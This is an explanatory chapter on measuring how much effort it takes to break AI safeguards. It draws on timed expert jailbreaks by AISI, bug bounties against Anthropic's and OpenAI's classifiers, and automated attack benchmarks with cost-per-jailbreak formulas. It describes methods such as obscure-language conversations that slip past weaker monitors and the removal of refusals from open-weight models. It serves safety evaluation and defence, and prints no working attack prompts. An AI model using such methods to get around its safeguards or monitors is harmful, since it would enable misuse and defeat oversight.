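The most direct way to measure attacker effort is to have skilled people attack a system and record how long they take. Many companies already pay for most of this through penetration tests, in which they hire security specialists to break into their computers and explain how they did it. The work looks much like crime because, as Anthropic notes, testers get in by unexpected means, extend their privileges and move from machine to machine, and only who is doing it and with whose permission makes it legitimate. Anthropic wants better ways to check that context, and until it has them, it intends Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing as well as real attacks.

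### What penetration testers record

Before a test begins, the client and the testers agree on its scope, its rules and a time budget. The scope lists the systems the testers may attack. The rules might forbid crashing a server or tricking employees into giving up passwords. The budget is often a week or two. Many clients also hand over an ordinary user account or the source code, so that they don't pay testers to spend days obtaining something a real attacker will get sooner or later.

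These choices affect how much effort the test measures. If the easiest way in is a phone call to the help desk and the rules forbid such calls, the testers can only measure a harder route. If they start with an account, the hours they record don't include the work of stealing one.

Afterwards the testers usually give the client a list of flaws, with a severity rating for each, instructions for reproducing it and advice on fixing it. The rating partly reflects effort. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw scores lower if an attacker needs special conditions, an existing account or a victim's help. But the system doesn't record how many hours the flaw took to find. Few clients mind, because they are paying to learn what to fix, and knowing the search time doesn't help them fix it.

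The hours spent finding each flaw are also hard to define. Testers follow several leads at once, and a detail from a failed lead may later prove essential. They bring scripts and habits from earlier jobs. The same problem arose with the students in the Chalmers experiment.

Dividing the total testing time by the number of flaws found doesn't help much in estimating how long an attacker would need. Suppose two testers work a combined 160 hours over ten eight-hour days and find four serious flaws. The average is 40 hours per flaw, but they may have found the first within two hours by a well-known method and the last on the final afternoon. For an attacker who needs only one way in, the two hours matter more than the average. If the testers find nothing serious, the result is right-censored at 160 hours, and the client has learned little about what an attacker could find in 1,000 hours.

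### Red team work factor

Around 2000, Gregg Schudel of BBN Technologies and Bradley Wood of Sandia National Laboratories proposed using "adversary work factor" to measure how well a computer system is defended. They had experience of red team experiments for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They revived the work factor that Saltzer and Schroeder had described 25 years earlier, but proposed estimating it by watching professional attackers. A red team gets a definite goal, such as altering a particular file, and records how much work it takes to achieve it. Repeating the exercise with an extra defence should show how much work that defence adds.

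Repeating the attack is the difficult part. A team that has already attacked a system is familiar with it, so it may be faster the second time even though the defences are stronger. A new team avoids this problem but has different skills. In the earlier example of a mixed population, slow attackers needed 19 times as long as fast ones, and a difference of that size between two teams would hide the effect of almost any single defence. Researchers could average out differences between teams by using many of them, but good red teams are expensive, and commercial testers have never routinely made such measurements.

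The measured time also has to include preparation. A team might study a system for three weeks and then attack it in ten minutes, and counting only those ten minutes would make the system look far weaker than it is.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

AI testers have taken up the timing of attacks more readily, partly because universal jailbreaks give them a definite goal. The AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a framework for such tests in February 2025. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* asks developers to follow five steps:

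1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A policy that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop people who can use the system from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the framework.
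3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red teams attacking the whole system or single parts of it, from fixed sets of test prompts, or from automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why. AISI suggests showing this justification to outsiders for criticism and publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

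Timed attacks belong to the third step, but how to read their results depends on the requirement set in the first. If an expert needs seven hours to break a safeguard, that may be plenty when the requirement concerns curious teenagers and far too little when it concerns an organised group with a year to work on it.

The framework lets developers set their own requirement, so they could choose a lenient one. Common Criteria also lets developers pick their own target, but its levels are public, so a buyer can see at once when a developer has chosen a low one. AISI's closest equivalent is a template of specific questions, which makes developers' answers easier to compare. The main protection against a lenient requirement is still an outside reviewer who is willing to object.

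### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, compares AISI's own timings for two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and over 7 hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

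In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) called this real progress and more than he would have hoped for six months earlier. In the meantime, several developers had trained models more thoroughly to refuse, added real-time monitoring of conversations, and put more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

However, the 40-fold figure compares two different kinds of effort. The expert who needed 10 minutes found and applied a weakness that was already public, so that time mostly reflects the effort of using an attack and excludes the work of discovering it. The 7 hours went into developing a new attack. If the first system had blocked the public attack, the expert might have needed another 20 minutes or another 20 hours. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms for the Chalmers data, the first system failed in the standard attack phase, while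 the second lasted into the innovative phase. The second system therefore offers a real gain against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but the figure is weaker evidence of how the two systems compare against an inventive attacker.

The data also include only one break per system. Under the simple model with a constant hazard rate, the time to a single breach varies a great deal. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For 7 hours against 10 minutes, *r* is 42, so the second system would take this much longer by luck in about one in 43 comparisons. A 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of the average times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The second system was therefore probably harder for AISI's experts to break, but two breaks are too few to determine whether it was twice as hard or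 several hundred times as hard.

AISI has studied more than 30 systems and offers this pair as an example. When the UK government announced the results, it described a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests a general trend, but AISI reported much less progress for some systems and for most subjects outside biology.

AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. This makes measurement easier because none of the timings is right-censored. Each one is an amount of effort that was enough, at least for this team.

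### Differences between subjects, developers and kinds of access

Davies gave approximate times for other comparisons, and some of the gaps are nearly as large as the one between the two systems.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
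| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row shows that a single figure for a model can be misleading. Developers have built separate monitoring models that look only for certain subjects, especially biological weapons, and these don't stop requests about anything else. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, since a developer can block more without annoying ordinary users. Davies thinks this explains why outsiders get conflicting impressions when a company publishes strong results for a new model and someone posts a toxic answer from it on social media within hours. Both can be accurate because they concern different requests.

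Safeguard coverage is uneven even within one subject. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests in supposedly well-defended areas without any jailbreak. An average jailbreak time for the subject would be meaningless for those requests.

The kind of access an attacker has matters most when the developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can easily remove the model's trained refusals and run it without any monitoring. AISI's attack times for such models were very short, similar to those for poorly defended closed models. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies that people have already downloaded. Attacks may also be easier for customers who can retrain a closed model through the developer's service or use a version without some of the usual safeguards.

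More capable models were, on the whole, only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with AISI. AISI compared the models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in those scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This gives little support to some researchers' expectation that safeguards would improve by themselves as models became more intelligent, because a clever enough model would recognise what an attacker was trying to do. The comparison uses attack success rates rather than hours, and GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, but the link would have to be much stronger to explain a jump in attack time from minutes to hours.

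A model's capability can even help the attacker, who can hold the whole conversation in an obscure language or code that the model understands but its weaker monitoring model doesn't. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort developers put into them. In the final month before it launched Fable 5, for example, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards.

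### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI publishes detailed results that count attempts for its newest models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting the pass rate against *n* gives a survival curve like R(e), with effort measured in attempts instead of hours. Astra's curve is better than those of earlier models.

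On a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but these rates can't show how many more hours an expert would need. If every attempt succeeded independently at these rates, the average number needed for one success would rise from about 2.4 to about 12, which might take a person an extra half hour. An attacker who learns from refusals could need fewer attempts, and someone who wants a universal jailbreak could need far more.

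The system card gives two further reasons for caution about such scores. OpenAI generated its fixed sets of prompts with automated attackers that were trying to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse on them. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more believable. The card's jailbreak tests also target the model alone, while a person attacking the finished product would also face the classifiers that surround it.

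According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the company's November model. An attacker who wants the model's full abilities could therefore spend weeks on either a jailbreak or a convincing application. Timing experts as they attack Fable measures only the effort a jailbreak takes.

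### What an expert hour includes

Davies called the time his team needs a "pretty rough metric" and said that AISI was working on better ones. It is rough largely because a figure of seven hours leaves out the testers' earlier experience. By late 2025 the team had spent two years attacking systems from most of the leading developers, and an equally talented newcomer would first have to gain that experience.

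The team also keeps improving because, according to Davies, each advance by the defenders has led the attackers to develop more sophisticated methods. Comparing results over time therefore means comparing a new safeguard tested by today's team with an old one tested by last year's. If AISI's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, they would have needed 14 hours for the second system at their earlier speed, and the gap would have been about 80-fold. One remedy would be to keep an old system unchanged and time new testers on it, which would at least show how they compare with one another. This would work less well for the original team, who already know how to break the system.

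Special access also makes testers faster. OpenAI says it gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological requests. The testers could read the monitoring models' reasoning, which helped them find weaknesses, whereas an ordinary attacker sees little more than a refusal. OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement so the testers could examine one part at a time.

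Enforcement could greatly increase the effort an attack takes. Suppose an expert sends 420 prompts over seven hours, one a minute, and the monitors flag half of them. If the developer bans an account after ten flagged prompts, an outsider would use up 21 accounts to send the same prompts. AISI didn't name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison, so readers can't tell whether its experts had the same access to both.

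These advantages suggest that an equally skilled outsider would need more time than AISI did. The testers' hours are still the right measure if the aim is to find weaknesses before release, because a developer learns more from each expensive day of testing when the testers have these advantages.

Attackers sometimes need expertise outside AI as well. The AISI team in the OpenAI tests combined specialists in attacking models, who know how to get an answer, with specialists in biosecurity, who can judge whether the answer is any good. A single attacker would rarely have both skills, and might stop early with a jailbreak that produces confident but wrong answers.

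Pay affects the figures too. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, hiring a professional for seven hours of lawful work would cost only $1,400, but a criminal might struggle to hire one at any price. Pay also influences how long people persist. Salaried testers keep going until their budget runs out, while most of the Chalmers students lost interest after a breach or two. People paid only for success have reason to abandon hard targets, which is a problem for bug bounties. Counting hours of human work also leaves out the work computers do. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a tester could leave such a program running overnight while recording almost no time.

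The widest gap is between experts and novices. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this. The missing measurement matters because many safety arguments, including the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, are about novices. There may be no factor for converting expert hours into novice hours, because many novices would never invent a new universal jailbreak but could follow written instructions for one within minutes. For them, the relevant time is how long it takes someone more skilled to find a jailbreak and share it.

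## Bug bounties and the price of a break

A developer can offer a reward for a break and see whether anyone claims it, instead of paying experts by the hour. Software companies call this a bug bounty, and hundreds of them run one, often through a platform such as HackerOne that recruits researchers and passes on their reports. Its main aim is to find and fix flaws, but the reward also gives a rough measure of attacker effort in dollars, because few people will do $50,000 worth of work to earn $10,000.

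### Cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Customers at the time couldn't tell which of two products was more secure, so developers had little commercial reason to improve security. He thought a dollar figure would let developers compete on it.

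A bounty is an easy way to get an upper bound on a product's cost to break. If a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on the product and someone sells it one, a criminal could presumably have bought the attack for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. A rival could pay for this test without the maker's agreement.

To get a lower bound on the cost to break its own product, the maker offers a reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. If the reward is $20,000 by then, anyone who could find another flaw for less could profit by reporting it. Nobody does, so Schechter concludes that the cost to break is at least $20,000. To avoid overpaying for easy flaws, the maker can start with a small reward and raise it over time. A researcher who already knows of a flaw might wait for a larger reward, but will get nothing if someone else reports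 it first.

The lower bound from an unclaimed bounty can be far below the true cost of a break. RSA once offered $200,000 for factoring a 2,048-bit challenge number, and nobody claimed the prize. The computation would have cost about $26 quadrillion, assuming a trillion GPU-years at $3 per GPU-hour.

The cost to break a system also covers only the first success. Schechter notes that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if a thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) similarly reasons that the unclaimed reward for a product should at least equal the total value of what all its customers protect with it. Rewards for widely used software almost never reach that level, so Ozment saw more value in comparing the rewards for rival products.

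### Why a reward may go unclaimed

Schechter's lower bound holds only if enough skilled people know about the offer, think it worth their time, trust the company to pay, and have no better buyer.

A $25,000 reward is worth pursuing for a researcher who values her time at $200 an hour if she expects to need fewer than 125 hours on average, assuming she has the same chance of success in every hour she works. If researchers like her don't try, they presumably expect the job to take longer, but they could be wrong, as when someone who would need 60 hours guesses 300.

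Competition also discourages people, because many prizes go only to the first person to succeed. If ten equally able people must each spend 50 hours preparing before they have any chance of winning, a single $25,000 prize is worth an average of $2,500 to each of them, or at most $50 an hour.

Ozment points out that a company doesn't know how many people are testing its product, which makes it hard to tell a strong product from one that nobody has looked at. He suggests charging testers a lower fee for submitting reports if they register in advance, so that the company can count them.

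Companies can also cheat by refusing to pay, or by planting a bug for an accomplice to "find", which resets a rising reward to its starting level. Schechter proposes a trusted third party that checks reports and makes sure researchers are paid. Bounties can be expensive even for honest companies. To advertise a $20,000 level of security, a company has to keep paying $20,000 for each new flaw, and customers often find a flurry of them after release by using the product in ways its testers never tried.

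Data from bounty programmes suggest that researchers' attention also fades over time. The chance of finding a bug falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since a programme began, so it is about 60% lower after ten months than after one, even though later bugs earn higher rewards on average. Researchers have a strong incentive to move to newer programmes, so a drop in reports may mean that fewer people are looking. Because the chance falls slowly and never reaches zero, a month without reports is weak evidence that no flaws remain.

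### Bounties and exploit prices

An exploit broker may pay a researcher more for a serious flaw than the company whose product contains it. Brokers buy undisclosed attacks and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish their prices. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for the best attacks on iPhones and Android phones. The broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a complete iPhone attack in April 2024. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, with bonuses that can take the total past $5 million. If nobody claims Apple's reward, it could be because nobody has a suitable attack or because someone who had one sold it to a broker.

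Broker prices aren't a clean measure of difficulty either. Operation Zero attributed its offer to high demand. In May 2020 the broker Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because researchers had submitted too many. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus costs such as discovery, maintenance and the risk of exposure. An attack on a phone that diplomats carry can therefore fetch far more than an equally difficult attack on an obscure program.

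Buyers also pay for different things. A bounty may reward a single flaw, while a broker may want a chain of several that reliably takes over a phone. Ellis warns that people often confuse the two. For well-defended targets, most of a chain's lifetime cost comes from keeping it working as the manufacturer releases updates.

OpenAI's general bug bounty programme pays up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026), more than three times the $50,000 that the company offers for a universal biology jailbreak. This gap doesn't show that the jailbreak is easier to find than the bugs that earn the top payout. A low price for the jailbreak on the criminal market wouldn't show that either, because few people want to buy help with a biological weapon and many of those who do have little money.

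### Anthropic's private and public programmes

The best-documented AI bounties tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to a private programme on HackerOne, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. A jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions could earn $15,000, and partial successes earned less.

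None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level of detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the total effort from usage logs, adjusts the estimate using the hours participants reported, and warns that the result may be too high.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. There were no prizes at first, but after two days Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants cleared all eight, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put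 AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

| | Private programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Feedback | One retry after grading | Automatic grading throughout |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

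The difference in feedback probably mattered a lot. Participants in the private programme mostly had one chance to improve a report after learning which answers had passed. In the demonstration, people quickly learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that this made the task easier than a real attack, because a criminal can test instructions only by trying to follow them. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate people who kept triggering them.

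The filters had probably changed too. The private prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic had since developed a version that blocked much less, and it used the demonstration to prepare for deploying the filters in its products. A less strict filter is easier to bypass. It may also be easier to find one method that works on eight questions about one kind of weapon than on ten questions about several.

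Luck alone could explain the difference in universal jailbreaks. If one such jailbreak had turned up at random in the two programmes' 8,420 hours, it would have had a 44% chance of falling in the demonstration. The fact that four people cleared every question is stronger evidence that the demonstration was easier, although two of them did so without a general method.

Payments averaged about $20 an hour in the private programme and $15 in the demonstration, so many participants were evidently working as much for interest or reputation as for money. At $200 an hour, the demonstration's 3,700 hours would have cost $740,000, so a $20,000 prize is a poor guide to the cost of hiring the same crowd.

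### Results for later classifiers

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported bounty results for four versions of the company's filters. The first resembled the 2025 design, with one filter for prompts and another for answers. The second checked prompts and answers together, so it could catch harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. The third used a lightweight filter to select conversations for a second filter that needed more compute, and the fourth replaced the lightweight filter with a probe of the model's internal activity.

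Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

| Version | Prompts sent by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
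| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the final version about a quarter as often per prompt as in the first. That is encouraging, but they found only 14 across both versions. If the two versions were equally strong and the vulnerabilities fell at random among all the prompts, the final version would still have had one or none about 15% of the time.

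The lack of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. If universal jailbreaks were as hard to find as in the public demonstration, which produced one in 3,700 hours, the testers would still have had a 63% chance of finding none. The two tests had different rules, but a bounty of this size can't show that the newer filters are much harder to break with a universal jailbreak.

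The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the first version reported an average of 27 hours' work, which leaves out everyone who failed. At the final test's pace of about 114 prompts an hour, the 695,000 prompts would have taken about 6,100 hours, or about 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. The higher figure is a better guide to how much work a mixed crowd does for each success, because the 27-hour average covers only people who were unusually skilled or lucky.

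The two-stage filter is a good test of Schechter's argument. No bounty participant claimed the full reward for a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Schechter's lower bound may still be correct, because the testers' work could have cost more than $35,000. But a developer who concluded from the unclaimed reward that no universal jailbreak existed would have been wrong.

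### OpenAI's biology bounties and an unpaid programme

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for biology jailbreaks. In July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, and again that September for GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. The GPT-5 rules also required the universal prompt to avoid triggering moderation. The following April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the number of questions to five.

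In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. The announcement gives no figures for participants, hours or successful claims. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed the old one, or because it wanted more people to take part. The $50,000 shows what OpenAI is willing to pay for a jailbreak, but without those figures it is very weak evidence of how much effort it takes to find one.

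Researchers can also use their skills elsewhere, such as in a competition with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after its suspension, Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, but it pays no reward. Without a reward, Schechter's argument can't establish a lower bound above zero on the price of a break, however few reports arrive. The programme's terms are unusually open, though. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

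### What bounties miss

Criminals are the most obvious group that bounties miss. Ozment observes that a company won't hear about a flaw if the finder would rather exploit it or can sell it for more than the reward. Someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to give up a working jailbreak for $50,000, and may keep it for later. Anthropic screens participants for ethical judgement, which makes them safer to work with but less like the attackers it worries about.

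The rules can also discourage useful findings. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The private programme's results support him. Participants got the model to answer the hardest question in only four reports, but the easiest in more than 30. Anthropic paid for partial successes, but in the later programmes it raised rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones. That makes sense for studying attackers who need many answers, but it gives researchers less reason to look for other kinds of break.

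Confidentiality terms keep some bounty results from outsiders. OpenAI's terms for its GPT-5.5 bounty cover every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme can't disclose even a repaired jailbreak without the company's consent. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, argue that these agreements leave researchers unsure whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some capable people may refuse to sign, which also makes an unclaimed reward weaker evidence that a safeguard is hard to break.

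Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that developers have a good reason for some secrecy, since publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed would give attackers a working method. But they think permanent secrecy mainly protects the companies' reputations, and they want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

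Several companies don't include jailbreaks in their disclosure programmes. Google says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it asks people to use the reporting tools in its products instead. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They add that Google's tools let people report a single bad answer but have no place to describe a method. Developers can't always repair a model as quickly as ordinary software, but that is a weak reason to refuse detailed reports.

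In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging such reports, because a record that the company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this explains SpaceXAI's silence.

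One proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. It would grade jailbreaks, alert every affected developer, and publish statistics on how often people find them and how long repairs take. To estimate attacker effort from those statistics, readers would also need to know how many people tried and failed, and how long they spent.

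## Automated attacks and their cost in money and computation

Automated attacks make some kinds of effort much easier to count. A program that sends prompts can log every one, and AI developers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A tester can therefore report how many dollars or computer operations an attack took without having people record their hours. However, most published results for automated attacks give only a success rate.

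### Success within a fixed budget

An attacker's success rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 54 models' safeguards against requests about chemical weapons, which reports the chance of a break in one attempt. The November 2026 figures are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures compare the two models fairly at one attempt, but they don't measure how quickly the risk grows with more attempts.

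Allowing more attempts also hides effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. The first writes it immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth request. A test that allows ten tries gives both models a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much work.

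The choice of budget can change which attack looks best. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small models. On one model, attack A beat attack B by 32 percentage points under the original settings. Attack B won by 50 points after the researchers changed how many answers each attack could collect and how attack A searched for them.

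They also found that the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for common refusal phrases, but only 2.7% according to an AI judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Using the second figure instead of the first would make the estimated cost per success about 36 times higher.

### Cost per success

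The simplest way to include effort is to divide the average spend per request by the success rate. If an attack costs an average of $5 per harmful request and works 20% of the time, each success costs an average of $25. In the defamatory article example, a success takes one try on the first model and ten on the second, so the difference between the models is visible again.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use this measure to test a defence that looks for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation. They ran seven automated attacks on a small model with and without the defence, using 120 harmful requests. The defence multiplied the cost per success by between 3.1 and 122, depending on the attack.

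The 122-fold figure is much less certain than it looks, because one more success would have reduced it to about 80. That attack's success rate fell from 86.7% (104 requests) to 1.7% (2 requests), which accounts for a 52-fold increase. The rest came from the attack running longer before it succeeded or stopped.

Miah and colleagues also use different units for different attacks, counting conversation turns for some and separate attempts or rounds of refinement for others. Their ratios therefore show how much the defence hampers each attack, but not which attack takes the least effort. An average over many requests is a suitable measure for an attacker who will take any answer, but someone who wants one particular answer may need much more effort, or may never get it.

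### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that puts a dollar price on universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. A program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Testing all 1,500 candidates on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tested each candidate on eight requests in each of the five domains. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tested it on 24 new ones there, and if it again worked on at least half, they tested it on the full set of 72. The table counts candidates that were universal in at least one domain at the end.

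| Model | Universal among 1,000 random candidates | Universal among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's candidates worked 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, expert and random success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both methods found largely the same weak points. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to compare the two models, but it greatly understates how vulnerable they are to an experienced attacker.

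The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the expert's wages or the months or years of work behind the collection of techniques. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), acknowledges that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

The announcement also overstates one result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. The technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

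### The cost of finding the first jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 by dividing its total spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole search of Grok 4.5 must have cost about $3,700. An attacker may need only one jailbreak. If each random candidate has a 6.3% chance of being universal, finding the first also costs about $58 on average, and half of attackers would find one within 11 candidates, for about $40.

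Timm and colleagues think this simple average leaves out two things. An attacker has to check that a jailbreak works reliably before depending on it, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on one idea. They therefore built a separate estimate of the cost of the first jailbreak:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *D*

Here *c* is the average price of one request to the model. It depends on the developer's prices and on how much text the model reads and writes.

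The bracket gives the average number of requests the attacker uses per candidate. A careful attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless at least four work. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes this screen 97% of the time, while one that works on 10% passes 0.5% of the time. A share *s* of candidates pass, and the attacker tries each of these on 95 more requests, for a total of 103.

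The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the fewest requests a test needs to have only a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75%, and at least an 80% chance of correctly accepting one with a rate of 85%. But the formula sets the pass mark at 78 successes out of 103, which a jailbreak with a true rate of 75% would reach more than a third of the time. Keeping that error to 5% would require a pass mark of about 85 successes. The estimate therefore describes a less strict attacker than the sample size suggests.

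If a pool contains *V* candidates and *W* of them are expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation test, the attacker goes through an average of *V* / *W* candidates before finding one that passes. When calculating *W*, the researchers treat success rates below 50% as zero and those above 90% as 100%, but this has little effect on the result.

*D* corrects for near-duplicates. The researchers measure how similar two candidates are by the share of techniques they have in common, ignoring any that every candidate uses. If ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, *D* is 1. If each pair overlaps by 30%, *D* is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and if all ten are the same, it is 10.

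Suppose that a request costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, costing about 88 cents, and tries 50 candidates, for a total of $44. If *D* is 2, the estimate rises to $88.

The duplicate correction doesn't fit the attacker that the formula describes, who tries candidates in random order. If ten out of 1,000 candidates work, such an attacker will find the first after about 91 tries on average, whether the ten are variations on one idea or unrelated. If the ten are identical, the formula gives 1,000 tries, so the correction probably overstates the cost of finding the first jailbreak. Overlap still matters for other reasons, because a developer can block ten variations with one repair, and ten similar successes are weaker evidence about the success rate than ten independent ones.

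The researchers also calculated the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and runs all 103 requests on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
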